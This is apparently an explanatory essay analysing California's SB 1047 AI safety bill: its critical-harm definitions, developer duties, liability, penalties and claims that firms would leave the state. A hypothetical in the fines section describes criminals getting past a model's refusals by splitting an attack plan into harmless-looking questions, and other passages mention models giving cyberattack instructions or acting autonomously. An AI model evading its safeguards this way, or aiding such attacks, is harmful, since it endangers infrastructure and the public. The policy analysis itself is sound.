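| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon | Mass casualties | Someone created or used the weapon |
| Cyberattack on critical infrastructure | Mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage | The model carried out the attack or gave precise instructions for it |
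| Largely autonomous crime | Mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage | The model acted with limited human oversight, and its conduct would have been a certain kind of crime if a human had done it |
| Other grave harm | Comparable to the other three | The harm was to public safety and security |

Financial damage alone could not meet the weapons clause. A nerve agent that killed hundreds of people would have counted, but a plant disease that ruined a year's harvest and made nobody ill would have counted only if it qualified as an "other grave harm", however much it cost.

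The cyberattack clause covered only attacks on "critical infrastructure", meaning systems whose loss would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, or public health and safety "in the state". The power grid and the water supply would clearly qualify, and a big bank's payment system probably would. A film studio would not, even if hackers cost it a billion dollars. The words "in the state" suggest that an attack on a water company in Florida would have counted only if it did serious damage in California. The requirement that a model carry out the attack or give "precise instructions" was added late. Earlier that summer, the clause had covered any cyberattack on critical infrastructure that a model enabled.

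The autonomy clause was wider in one respect, because it covered property of every kind. The model's conduct had to result in death, great bodily injury, or damage to or loss of property. It also had to be conduct that, if committed by a human, would be a crime under the Penal Code requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence. California defines some crimes, including securities fraud, in other codes, so a model that manipulated the stock market might have fallen outside the clause unless its conduct was also theft.

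That clause did not require a model to rebel against its owner. If a thief set a model to work and left it alone for a month, the model would have met the condition about limited oversight. It is less clear how a court would have applied the comparison with a human. For example, a model running a company's accounts might send $600 million to the wrong people. The clause did not specify whether to compare the model to a human who did this by mistake, which would not be a crime, or on purpose, which would be theft.

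### What the definition excluded

A harm did not count as critical if it came from information that an ordinary person could reasonably have found in a source other than a covered model or its derivatives. A developer could have pointed to a library book or a website, but not to a competitor's covered model that produced the same information.

However, models below the bill's thresholds counted as sources under the exclusion for publicly available information. Once a small, freely downloadable model could explain something, a covered model's developer could have argued that the information was already public. The exclusion would therefore have covered more information as small models improved.

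The bill's exception for publicly available information covered only harms from information a model provided. If a model itself broke into a power company's computers, its developer could not have used the exception by showing that hacking manuals are easy to buy. The exception is harder to apply when every fact is public but nobody has put the facts together, as when a model combines details from fifty technical papers into a plan that works. The words "reasonably" and "ordinary person" suggest that harm from such a plan would still have counted as critical, since few ordinary people could have assembled the plan themselves, but a developer could have argued otherwise.

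The definition also excluded some harms caused by a covered model combined with other software. If criminals wrote a hacking program, used a covered model only to translate its menus into Spanish, and then used the program to shut down a city's water supply, the harm would not have counted because the model added nothing to the program's ability to do damage.

The remaining exclusion was for harms that the developer's own "creation, storage, use, or release" of the model did not cause or materially enable. Zvi Mowshowitz lists it among the August changes and says a harm counted only if the developer caused or materially enabled it by failing to take reasonable care. The clause does not mention reasonable care, which came into the bill through the developer's duties. It is hard to think of a harm the clause would have excluded, because a model cannot cause harm unless someone creates it.

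### The earlier test

Until the June committee amendments, the bill used the term "hazardous capability". According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, a covered model had this capability if someone could use it to enable one of the listed harms in a way that would be "significantly more difficult" without access to a covered model.

The test compared how hard it would be to cause a harm with the model and without any covered model. For example, a model had a hazardous capability if it turned a chemist's two years of failed attempts to make a nerve agent into two months of successful ones. It had no such capability in that field if the job would be only slightly harder with just textbooks, search engines and smaller models. Because the comparison excluded all covered models, here too a developer could not have argued that a rival's covered model was just as helpful.

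A critical harm is an event, but the bill's earlier term, "hazardous capability," described something a model could have before anyone was hurt. The earlier definition also included abilities that appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned or otherwise modified the model.

The damage tests also differed. In the March text, the clauses on cyberattacks and autonomous crime mentioned only $500 million of damage, not casualties. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that supported the bill, called that figure "remarkably high" and pointed out that a developer could hardly measure it in preliminary tests. The group wanted the figure removed and property damage added to the weapons clause. Later texts added mass casualties to the cyberattack and crime clauses but kept the $500 million figure, and none added property damage to the weapons clause.

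The June amendments removed "hazardous capability" and the comparison that came with it. The July text, as Andreessen Horowitz quoted it in August, referred to "causing or enabling" a critical harm. Read literally, "enabling" might include a very small contribution, as when a word processor enables somebody to write a ransom note. Adding "materially" on 19 August ruled out that reading. Mowshowitz thinks courts would probably have required a significant contribution anyway. But Li, Lofgren and Andreessen Horowitz published their objections in the weeks when the bill's causal wording was loosest.

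### Checking the three claims

The claim that SB 1047 covered any misuse of AI was false for every version of the bill. Each version listed a few very serious harms, and most misuse was not among them. Midha named spear phishing (fraudulent messages written for a particular victim), deepfakes and misinformation as the attacks that mattered, but the bill usually would not have covered them. He was more accurate about whose misuse counted, because a developer did have to consider what strangers might do with modified copies, though only where the result could be a critical harm. The coalition's complaint about guarantees was also wrong, because the exemption was optional and its "reasonably exclude" test required less than a guarantee.

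No version covered every loss above $500 million either. The figure always applied only to damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure or from a largely autonomous crime. Ng's "such as" shows he was giving an example, but someone who had read only his letter could not have known that the cause of the damage mattered. The short summary in Mowshowitz's guide also leaves out the cause, defining critical harm as $500 million in damages or mass casualties, though the guide quotes the full definition further down. He had been more careful in the spring. In *Q and A on Proposed SB 1047*, he wrote of $500 million or more of damage "in especially worrisome ways" and added that he would appreciate clarification.

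The missing detail weakens Ng's main argument. He compared an AI model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender or a guided bomb, and asked readers to imagine a law that made motor manufacturers liable for any harmful use. A closer comparison would be a law that covered only mass-casualty bombs, only the most expensive motors, and only cases where the motor made a real difference to the bomb. Such a law would not have threatened the supply of blenders, though Ng could still have objected to it because he thought nobody knew how to stop people adapting a model to harmful ends.

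The phrase "science fiction" is both a claim about the bill's text and a forecast. The claim about the text was false, because two of the four clauses described people using AI to make weapons or attack infrastructure. Andreessen Horowitz itself argued in August that SB 1047 was unnecessary because federal law already made it a crime to create weapons of mass destruction or carry out large cyberattacks.

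Lofgren made the forecast more carefully in a letter of 7 August, which the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) published. She wrote that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties, and that the bill was "heavily skewed toward addressing hypothetical existential risks". Wiener (2024) replied four days later, in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, that "Terminator" risks were not the bill's focus. He named new pathogens and cyberattacks that shut down the electric grid or the banking system, and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had both identified weapons of this kind as a potential threat from their own models.

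Lofgren was right that no such disaster had happened, but "existential" was the wrong word for a definition that started at $500 million of damage. Later events have also made the forecast less convincing. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people make such weapons. That November it reported that hackers it believed were backed by the Chinese state had used its software to attack about thirty organisations, with the AI carrying out most of the operation.

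She was also right that SB 1047 left out misinformation, discrimination, deepfakes and job losses. Wiener did not dispute this. He replied that the California Legislature usually deals with such problems in separate bills, and he listed nine that it was considering at the time.

### Five invented incidents

Each incident is hypothetical and happens in California in 2026, after SB 1047 has become law as passed. All but the last involve a covered model.

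| Incident | Critical harm? | Why |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A gang uses a model to write messages and imitate voices, and steals $700 million from pensioners | No | It attacked no infrastructure, and people ran the fraud |
| A model repeats a method for making a toxin that is printed in standard textbooks, and a poisoner kills 200 people | No | The information was public |
| A model gives exact instructions for breaking into a power grid's control system, and the attack does $600 million of damage | Yes | Cyberattack on critical infrastructure |
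| A model helps design a radiological bomb that contaminates a port; nobody is hurt, but the clean-up costs $3 billion | Probably | Comparable severity |
| A small model that cost $5 million to train helps someone create a virus that kills thousands | No | The model was not covered |

Small changes to the facts would change several of these answers. For example, the fraud probably becomes a critical harm if the gang gives the model a bank account and a goal, then leaves it to choose the victims, write to them and move the money. In that case, the model has acted with limited oversight, its conduct has caused a loss of property, and theft is a crime under the Penal Code.

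The poisoning would count as a critical harm if the model did more than recite textbook material. If the poisoner's first three batches failed and the model worked out from a description of each one what had gone wrong, it would be giving advice that no textbook contains. The toxin would then be a biological or chemical weapon that a covered model had materially enabled, and 200 deaths are surely mass casualties.

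In the grid attack, a general explanation of how control systems work would not have been "precise instructions". The attack might also have missed the $500 million threshold, because the bill did not define "damage". Much of the cost of a blackout comes from closed shops and idle factories, not broken equipment, so the total might fall well short if a court counted only repairs. The threshold would also have risen with inflation every year from 2026. At 3% a year, it would have passed $600 million in 2032, and the damage from the same attack would no longer have reached it.

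### What stayed unclear

The bill did not say how many people "mass casualties" meant. Casualties normally include the injured as well as the dead. Emergency services often use the phrase for any incident that overwhelms local hospitals, which in a small town could mean a dozen people. A court might have required many more, because the bill used the phrase alongside nuclear weapons and $500 million of damage. California set a number in SB 53, which applies to risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

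The bill did not define "materially" either. Mowshowitz takes it to mean that the model's help had to be important to the outcome, so that things would have gone differently without it. A weaker reading requires only that the help be more than trivial. If a skilled biologist would have succeeded anyway but finished six months sooner with a model's help, the model materially enabled the attack under the weaker reading but arguably not under Mowshowitz's. The old "significantly more difficult" test was also a matter of degree, but it at least specified the comparison to make.

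The clause on other grave harms worried people who distrusted the state government. One commenter on Zvi Mowshowitz's LessWrong guide imagined Newsom seeing a misleading picture on X, declaring it a threat to democracy, and ordering the Attorney General to shut down xAI's Grok. Another replied that the bill was very specific about what counted as catastrophic.

The reply is mostly right. Under the final text's catch-all clause, a harm had to be grave, affect public safety and security, and be comparable in severity to a mass-casualty weapon or a $500 million attack. Courts usually interpret a general phrase at the end of a list in light of the items before it. As a16z pointed out, they can also consider a law's purpose, and the bill's findings mention weapons of mass destruction and cyberweapons, not false pictures. The catch-all was still the least predictable part of the definition. It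 was unclear whether it covered a cyberattack that did $400 million of damage, or whether a harm that fell just short of the limit in another clause could still count under this one.

### "Even the most basic functions"

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill ignored whether an AI system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. He wrote that it "applies stringent standards to even the most basic functions" as long as a large system was involved.

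Newsom's complaint fairly describes which developers had duties. Suppose a company uses more than 10^26 operations, costing $150 million, to train a model that only forecasts the weather. Nobody could plausibly make a weapon with it, but the company would still have needed a safety protocol, a way to shut the model down and an annual audit. Until June it could probably have claimed the limited duty exemption. *Thoughts on SB 1047* explains that the bill was meant to put requirements only on models that could do massive harm, and that those models are hard to identify precisely. The exemption helped to separate them from other models, so Newsom's complaint was more accurate in September than it would have been in May.

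The sentence is unfair if it means that SB 1047 regulated the functions themselves. A bank that used a covered model to summarise emails would have had no duties under the bill, and the model's developer would not have had to make the summaries accurate, unbiased or private, because the safeguards concerned only critical harms. The developer would have had to test the whole model because the leading models of 2024 were not divided into separate parts for tasks such as email and virology, and customers could use all of a model's capabilities.

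In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, Mowshowitz flatly denied that the bill restricted basic functions. He was right, but the developer of a harmless large model would still have had to pay for audits and complete paperwork. Whether those standards were "stringent" is a matter of opinion. Many of the bill's requirements depended on what was reasonable or appropriate for the risk, so the weather company's tests could have been short.

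Newsom also wrote that smaller, specialised models might turn out to be at least as dangerous as the ones the bill targeted. He was right that the bill would have missed them, as the invented virus shows. Senator Wiener's office complained that Newsom had criticised the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far. Both criticisms can be true, because size is only a rough guide to danger, and using it can include harmless models while missing dangerous ones. A coalition led by CalChamber had made the same argument in the spring, calling the definition of a covered model "simultaneously overly broad and too narrow".

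Newsom took the possibility of these harms seriously. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and noted that state agencies were already studying how AI might threaten the state's critical infrastructure.

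## What developers had to do and when the state could act against them

Many critics of SB 1047 accepted the goal of preventing bioweapons or blackouts but objected to holding the company that trained a model responsible for what somebody else did with it. In *Blenders Versus Bombs*, Ng wrote that keeping a model from contributing to such harms was "practically impossible for any AI builder to ensure". The June coalition letter on R Street's website warned of "criminal and civil liability for actions beyond their control". The trade group NetChoice made the strongest claim, writing in *Flicking the Kill Switch on California’s AI Leadership* that the bill "holds developers—not criminals—liable for misuse".

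NetChoice's claim was false for every version of the bill. Apart from the perjury clause, which the August amendments removed, the bill did not change criminal law. Someone who used a model to attack a power station would have faced the same charges with or without SB 1047. The accuracy of the other complaints depends on what the bill required of developers and what the Attorney General could do if they did not comply.

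### The duties in order

The California Legislature's enrolled text sets out a developer's duties in roughly the order in which a company builds and sells a model.

1. Before training, the developer had to write a safety and security protocol describing its protections, its tests and the conditions under which it would shut the model down. The protocol had to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the company had followed it. The developer also had to secure the model, be able to shut it down, and put senior staff in charge of compliance.
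2. Before releasing the model, the developer had to test whether it could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and keep records that would let a third party repeat the tests.
3. It had to take reasonable care to add appropriate safeguards, and to make the model's actions traceable.
4. It could not release the model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative would cause or materially enable a critical harm.
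5. From 2026, it had to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted copy of the report.
6. It had to send the Attorney General a signed statement of compliance within 30 days of release and every year after that, and report any safety incident within 72 hours of learning of it.

The second, third and fourth duties also applied to a company that did not release a model but used it for anything beyond training, testing and legal compliance. The July text had barred only "commercial or public" use of a model that posed an unreasonable risk, so the August amendments made the bill stricter in this respect.

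The bill named no particular test or safeguard. Developers had to "consider" industry practice and official guidance but did not have to follow either. *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, a supporters' guide to the August text, presents this as freedom for developers to choose their own methods. Andreessen Horowitz objected to this openness in its August letter to Wiener, arguing that nobody had agreed on how to measure AI safety and that auditors would have nothing to audit against. The firm had a point, because audits would have begun in January 2026 but the state had until January 2027 to issue binding rules for them. Auditors in the first year might have had only "best practices" to go by.

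The firm also warned that competitors could obtain a company's safety documents through a public records request. The July text did not exempt those documents from disclosure, although California's records law already gave trade secrets some protection. The August amendments exempted the unredacted protocols and audit reports that developers gave the Attorney General.

### From reasonable assurance to reasonable care

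The version of the California Legislature's *SB 1047* introduced in February came closest to demanding a guarantee. A developer without an exemption needed a protocol that gave "reasonable assurance" either that it would not produce a model with a hazardous capability or that its safeguards would be "sufficient to prevent critical harms". The word "reasonable" softened the requirement, but a nervous reader could still take it as a promise about the outcome.

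By 5 June, the safeguards only had to prevent an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. The California Legislature's text of that date also specified that reasonable assurance "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty", so later claims that developers had to guarantee safety contradicted the bill's definition. Brookings lists this confidence threshold first among the provisions that opponents misrepresented.

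Andreessen Horowitz objected, correctly, that the bill defined "reasonable assurance" only by what it was not. A developer could fairly ask how much less than certainty would be enough. Financial auditors use the same phrase to mean a high but not absolute level of confidence, and a court might have adopted that meaning.

Amendments in August replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" throughout the bill. The sponsors' *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* explains that models can behave in unexpected ways and that developers cannot foresee every harm. The new standard concerns how a developer behaves rather than how confident the evidence allows it to be.

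The difference between reasonable assurance and reasonable care matters most when the science is immature. A company might run every test known to its field and still be unable to tell whether its model would help someone make a virus. Under the July text, it would have had trouble claiming reasonable assurance. Under the enrolled text, it could argue that it had tested with reasonable care, and the dispute would then be over whether a sensible company would release a model with that doubt unresolved.

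The rule against releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk did not mention reasonable care. Read strictly, it could have applied to a developer that took every proper precaution but misjudged its model's risk. A court would more likely have judged the risk by what the developer knew or should have known at the time, because "unreasonable risk" is a term from negligence law, which uses that test. But the rule did not settle the question, and it gave critics their best argument that reasonable care might not be enough.

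### What negligence law already required

California's Civil Code already makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care, as the Senate Judiciary Committee noted when it considered the bill in April. To win a negligence case, an injured person has to prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused a real loss. Courts compare what the defendant did with what a sensible person would have done in the same position.

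The American judge Learned Hand expressed the idea as a formula in 1947. A person is negligent if they skip a precaution whose burden, B, is smaller than the probability of the harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

- B < P × L

If a flaw in a model creates a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $600 million cyberattack, the expected loss is $600,000. Under the Hand formula for negligence, a developer that could remove the flaw with $200,000 of extra testing ought to do so, but it would not have to spend $5 million. Juries rarely do this arithmetic, and for a new kind of AI risk, experts' estimates of the probability may differ by a factor of a thousand. The formula is still a good guide to what "reasonable" means, and it shows why a company's duty grows with the harm its model could do.

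Following industry practice is not a complete defence. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, two tugboats lost their barges in a storm that a working radio would have warned them about. Few tugs carried reliable radios at the time, but the court held the owner liable anyway, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt sensible precautions. SB 1047 would similarly have had courts consider how a developer's protocol compared with those of similar developers, along with the protocol's quality, whether the developer had followed it, and how rigorously the developer had investigated its risks. Under the bill, these factors were "relevant but not conclusive".

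A person can also be liable for negligence when someone else directly causes the harm. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a Los Angeles radio station offered cash to the first listener to find a disc jockey driving around the city. Two teenagers racing to win forced another driver off the road, killing him. The California Supreme Court held the station liable because it was foreseeable that the contest would lead to reckless driving.

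Liability is harder to predict when someone uses a product to commit a deliberate crime. In *Merrill v. Navegar* (2001), victims of a mass shooting in San Francisco sued the company that made the attacker's guns. The California Supreme Court ruled for the company, relying on a state statute that protected gun makers, which the Legislature repealed the following year. It is unclear how a California court would treat an AI developer whose model had helped a terrorist.

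Legal scholars mostly agreed that developers already faced some liability, but disagreed on whether it was enough. In a 2024 report for the research organisation RAND, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey wrote that tort law, the law of civil wrongs, exposed careless developers to considerable liability, though its application to AI was uncertain. The law professor Gabriel Weil argued in 2024 that negligence law would let developers who took reasonable care impose large risks without paying for them. He proposed strict liability, under which developers would pay for certain harms however careful they had been. SB 1047 did not impose strict liability. Lessig (2024), also a law professor, supported the bill in *Big Tech Is Very Afraid of a Very Modest AI Safety Bill*.

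Andreessen Horowitz disputed Wiener's argument that developers were already liable under existing law. It pointed out that a contract usually governs the use of software, and that when one does, California courts tend to bar negligence claims for purely financial losses. This applies well to a dispute between a software company and its customer, but much less to someone killed in an attack, who never signed a contract with the developer and whose loss is not financial.

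After the Aliso Canyon gas leak, the California Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that nearby businesses could not recover lost income through a negligence claim if they had suffered no injury or property damage. Many shops and factories closed by a blackout would face the same obstacle. SB 1047 would have allowed the Attorney General to recover "monetary damages" without defining them, so it might have covered some losses that ordinary negligence law did not.

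The heading in the firm's letter, "SB 1047 creates new civil liability", was correct. A developer that caused no injury could not lose a negligence case, but it could violate SB 1047 by failing to write a protocol or hire an auditor. The supporters' summary was right that developers already had to take reasonable care, but its claim that the bill only clarified existing law leaves out these new duties.

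The bill gave private plaintiffs no right to sue under it, but it might have helped them too. Neither supporters nor opponents said much about this. California's Evidence Code lets a court presume negligence when a defendant violates a statute and causes the kind of harm the statute was meant to prevent to the kind of person it was meant to protect. A victim could have sued for ordinary negligence and argued that the developer's violation of SB 1047 proved it.

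California lawmakers have since considered limiting developers' existing liability. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the bill offered developers immunity from civil claims over models certified by an approved private body. This immunity would have been worth little if developers could not already be sued. People also did not need SB 1047 to sue. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who had died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI for negligence and product defects.

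### The electric motor

Ng's comparison between AI models and electric motors is an argument about liability. In the version in *The AI PC Arrives*, an issue of his newsletter, he predicted that a law holding motor makers liable for every harmful use would cause some of them to shut down.

He was probably right about a law that imposes strict liability for other people's misuse, but no version of SB 1047 did that. Even the February text called for "reasonable safeguards".

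California already holds manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, a rule its Supreme Court established in 1963. But the maker of a motor that isn't defective is generally not liable for what another company builds with it. Ng is therefore right about motors under ordinary law, but people disagree about whether an AI model is enough like a motor.

Ng thought lawmakers should regulate applications, such as a medical device that uses AI, and leave the underlying technology alone. A regulator can test a medical device for its intended use, but nobody can list every use a general-purpose model might have. After the veto, he wrote in *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source* that regulating technology had been the bill's "fundamental mistake", and that the bill would have raised costs without improving safety.

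This approach works well for products whose makers want to obey the law, but badly for weapons, because a person making nerve gas at home will not apply for approval. The law can punish that person after an attack if they survive and the police find them. Before the attack, the model's developer may be the only company able to notice and reduce the danger.

American law already treats some ordinary products this way. Millions of people buy cold medicines containing pseudoephedrine, which criminals can turn into methamphetamine. Since 2006, federal law has required shops to keep these medicines behind the counter, check buyers' identification and limit how much each person can buy. A shop that follows these rules is not automatically liable if someone uses the medicine to make methamphetamine. SB 1047's duties were closer to this than to Ng's hypothetical motor law, though the rules for selling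 pseudoephedrine are much clearer than "take reasonable care".

Ng's objection to that vagueness was the stronger part of his case. In another letter, in *AI’s Cloudy Path to Zero Emissions*, he complained of "ambiguous and unreasonable requirements" that would lock out teams with no revenue to pay for lawyers and auditors. Few such teams could have afforded to train a model large enough for the bill to cover. But companies that could afford it would at first have had to guess what a court would consider reasonable.

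### What the Attorney General could ask a court for

Under the enrolled text, only the Attorney General could sue a developer for breaking the bill's safety rules. The Attorney General could not fine a developer directly, and had to persuade a court that the developer had violated the bill.

A court could fine a developer for breaching its safety duties only if the breach caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or posed "an imminent risk or threat to public safety". In principle, one injured person was enough. Zvi Mowshowitz's guide ties the fines to critical harm, but the clause did not require a harm that large.

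The clause's reference to theft did not exclude theft of the developer's own property. If spies had stolen a model because its developer neglected security, the Attorney General might therefore have sought to fine the developer before anyone misused the stolen copy.

The phrase "imminent risk or threat to public safety" was also ambiguous. If "imminent" described only the risk, even a distant "threat to public safety" would have been enough for a fine. Courts usually apply an adjective to both nouns in a short phrase like this, so the better reading is that the threat also had to be imminent.

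The bill stated no harm requirement for injunctions, which are court orders to do something or stop doing it. The sponsors' overview probably overstates the protection for developers when it says injunctions would still have been hard to get because existing California law reserves them for wrongs that threaten irreparable injury. In *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983), the California Supreme Court held that when a law specifically allows a public body to seek an injunction and the body is likely to win its case, a court should presume that the violation harms the public, though the defendant can try to rebut this.

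The Attorney General could also ask for money damages, legal costs and "any other relief that the court deems appropriate". Punitive damages required clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud.

Auditors and operators of computing clusters fell under separate rules. They faced fines of up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for later ones, up to a total of $10 million for related violations, even if no harm had occurred. The clause on auditors contained a drafting error. It cited the paragraph requiring developers to publish their audit reports, when it almost certainly should have cited the next one, which barred auditors from lying in those reports.

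The early texts gave the state different powers, and some were broader.

| | 7 February | 3 July | Enrolled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who could sue | Attorney General, who had to sue on reasonable cause | Attorney General; Labor Commissioner on whistleblowing | Attorney General |
| Fine for a developer's safety violation | No harm needed | No harm needed, for violations from 2026 | Harm or imminent risk needed, from 2026 |
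| Injunction | Harm or imminent risk needed | Harm or imminent risk needed | No condition stated |
| Shutdown order | No condition stated | Harm or imminent risk needed | Not mentioned; possible under general powers |
| Deletion order | Harm or imminent risk needed | Harm or imminent risk needed | Not mentioned; possible under general powers |

The February text required the Attorney General to sue whenever there was reasonable cause to believe that someone was violating the bill. By 5 June, the bill had been changed to let the Attorney General decide whether to sue.

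The claim that developers could be punished before any harm occurred was therefore true until 19 August. Under the bill's July text, a company that skipped its audit or wrote a poor protocol could have been fined millions of dollars even if its model had never hurt anyone. After 19 August, a developer that had caused no harm could be fined for a safety violation only if the violation posed an imminent danger.

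Andreessen Horowitz wrote when the July text was current, and it described the fines accurately. But it called shutdown and deletion orders "extraordinary remedies" without mentioning that a court could issue them only for a model that had caused harm or posed an imminent risk. The bill stated that condition immediately after the words Andreessen Horowitz quoted.

The August amendments nearly reversed the July arrangement by requiring harm or imminent danger for fines but no longer for injunctions. Many people noticed only the change to fines. Marcus, in *Why California’s AI safety bill should (still) be signed into law*, quoted the technology ethicist Carissa Véliz's complaint that the Attorney General could no longer sue over negligent safety practices "before a catastrophic event occurs". Consumer Watchdog, citing TechCrunch, reported that the state could now seek an injunction only after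 an event. The enrolled text contained no such limit. Tech Policy Press more accurately reported that the change cut the Attorney General's ability to seek civil penalties before harm.

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Zvi Mowshowitz's guide asked whether anyone could still sue a developer that had no safety protocol. Another correctly answered that the company would be breaking the law and that the state could seek an injunction. The company would probably have paid no fine for lacking a protocol, but a court could have held it in contempt if it ignored the injunction.

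### The fine for a $200 million model

The largest fine for a developer's safety violation depended on what the computing used to train the model would have cost at market prices. For a model trained with $200 million of computing, the limits were:

- first violation: 10% × $200 million = $20 million
- any later violation: 30% × $200 million = $60 million

These were maximums, and a court could have set a much smaller fine. The February text based the maximums on the whole cost of developing the model, except labour. If the same company had also spent $50 million on data and failed experiments, its maximum fines under that text would have been $25 million and $75 million.

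The bill did not explain how to count violations. If a company skipped its tests, left out a safeguard and released a dangerous model, a prosecutor might have called that three violations and asked for $20 million for the first and $60 million for each of the other two, or $140 million in all. The company would have answered that the higher fine was for a "subsequent" violation, meaning one that came after an earlier penalty. The bill capped the total fines for related violations by auditors and cluster operators, but not by developers.

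In a real disaster, damages could have mattered far more than the fine, because the bill set no limit on them.

### One cyberattack, two developers

In this hypothetical, the enrolled text is law, and two companies, Alder and Birch, each release a model in 2027 that they trained with $200 million of computing. In each case, criminals get the model to give exact instructions for breaking into a power grid's control system, and their attack does $600 million of damage.

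Alder committed in its protocol to six weeks of testing by outside security experts, and it kept that commitment. The testers found that the model could help with attacks on industrial equipment, so Alder trained it to refuse, added monitoring and tested it again. The criminals got past these safeguards by splitting their plan into hundreds of harmless-looking questions, a method that nobody had reported before. Alder discovered this two days after the attack, told the Attorney General the next morning and blocked the method.

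The Attorney General would have examined Alder's test records and compared its protocol with those of its rivals. If the court decided Alder had taken reasonable care, the company would most likely have owed nothing under SB 1047, despite the $600 million in damage. Its main worry would have been the release rule, which did not mention care. Jurors who know the outcome also tend to think it was easy to foresee. And once Alder knew about the method, leaving it open would have been a new decision, and much harder to defend.

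Birch had also promised six weeks of testing, but cut it to four days when a competitor announced a launch. One tester warned by email that the model had produced most of a working attack on a water company's controls, and nobody replied until after the release.

Birch had broken its duty to carry out the protocol as written, and probably its duties on testing and safeguards too. The Attorney General would still have had to prove that these failures caused the damage. Birch would have argued that the criminals would have succeeded anyway, but the tester's email would have made that hard to believe. Birch could have faced a fine of up to $20 million for a first violation, a damages claim of up to hundreds of millions of dollars, and perhaps punitive damages, since malice in California law can include conscious disregard for other people's safety. The grid's owner could have brought its own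 negligence case and used the same email.

Suppose the tester had gone to the Attorney General a week before the attack, as the bill's whistleblower rules allowed. Under the July text, the state could have sought a fine of up to $20 million for the skipped tests alone, but to get an injunction withdrawing the model, it would have had to prove that the model had already done harm or posed an imminent risk. Under the enrolled text, the fine would have required that proof, but the Attorney General could have immediately asked a court to order Birch to finish its tests or take the model down.

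## Whether AI companies would have left California

A company might have decided to leave California rather than risk a lawsuit like the one against Birch. Chamber of Progress, which opposed SB 1047, wrote that the bill would encourage technology companies "to flee the state", taking their tax revenue with them, and that the threat of perjury charges would force developers out. Other opponents expected engineers and founders to leave. Lofgren warned in her August letter to Wiener that companies might not offer their models in California.

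Leaving California can mean different things. A company can move its headquarters and a few dozen executives while thousands of engineers stay, or it can block Californian customers without moving anyone.

### OpenAI's letter and Wiener's answer

The best-known version of this claim came from OpenAI, which is based in San Francisco. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener on 21 August 2024, a week before the Assembly vote (OpenAI, 2024). Kwon opposed the bill, though he supported the goal of developing frontier models safely and thanked Wiener's staff for months of discussion.

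Most of the letter is about who should regulate AI. Kwon argued that chemical, biological and nuclear risks are matters of national security, and that federal bodies such as the Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies have the expertise to manage them. In Kwon's view, states competing for the same few experts would spread them too thinly. Kwon also preferred one federal framework to differing state laws, partly because it would help the country compete with China. The letter listed several alternatives to SB 1047: President Biden's executive order on AI, OpenAI's and other laboratories' voluntary commitments to the White House, and three bills in Congress that OpenAI supported. Kwon thought states could usefully pass laws on deepfakes and bias in hiring, and help build data centres and power plants.

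In a few lines of the letter, Kwon quoted Lofgren's view that there was a real risk that companies would incorporate elsewhere or not release models in California. He then predicted that SB 1047 would "lead California's world-class engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state", but did not threaten that OpenAI itself would go. Bloomberg reported at the time, citing an anonymous source, that OpenAI had paused talks about expanding its San Francisco offices because of uncertainty over regulation.

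Wiener replied in a press release that OpenAI had not criticised any provision of the bill. That was nearly right, since Kwon objected to the state's role rather than to a particular duty. The national-security argument was also weaker than it first appears, because the enrolled bill required developers to consider guidance from the federal AI Safety Institute, made an exception where its requirements strictly conflicted with a federal contract, and did not apply where federal law preempted it.

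Wiener agreed that Congress would ideally handle the issue but doubted that it would. Congress passed none of the three bills before its session ended in January 2025, and Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order that same month.

Fortune reported that Wiener called OpenAI's point about relocation a "tired argument", because the bill would still apply to businesses that served Californians from elsewhere. In his release, Wiener added that the industry had made the same prediction about California's data privacy law, and that it had not come true.

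### Where a developer had to be

The enrolled text's definition of a developer did not depend on where a company had its headquarters, was incorporated or kept its chips. Incorporating in another state, the first risk Lofgren named, would therefore not have changed whether the bill applied to a company. Most large American technology companies are already incorporated in Delaware.

Wiener's release said the bill applied to companies "doing business in California", but the bill's text had no such limit. The phrase was not in its definitions or its list of duties. The California Legislature's June committee analysis gives the earlier and amended definitions of a developer, and neither depends on where a company is located or does business.

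Other bills do require a connection to the state. A California climate bill that National Law Review described in 2023 applied to companies that did business in the state and had more than $500 million in annual revenue, although it didn't define "doing business." The privacy law that Wiener cited covers businesses operating in California and exempts commercial conduct that takes place wholly outside the state. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 applied only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York.

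Read literally, SB 1047 would have governed a French company that trained a model in France and sold it only to French banks. A court would almost certainly have rejected that reading, because California courts presume that a state law does not govern conduct outside the state unless the Legislature clearly intended it to. In *Sullivan v. Oracle* (2011), the state Supreme Court applied California's overtime rules to visiting employees for the days they worked in the state, but did not let them use another California law to claim overtime for work in other states.

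Wiener's description was therefore defensible, and probably close to what a court would have decided. But it depended on a judge adding a limit that the Legislature had left out.

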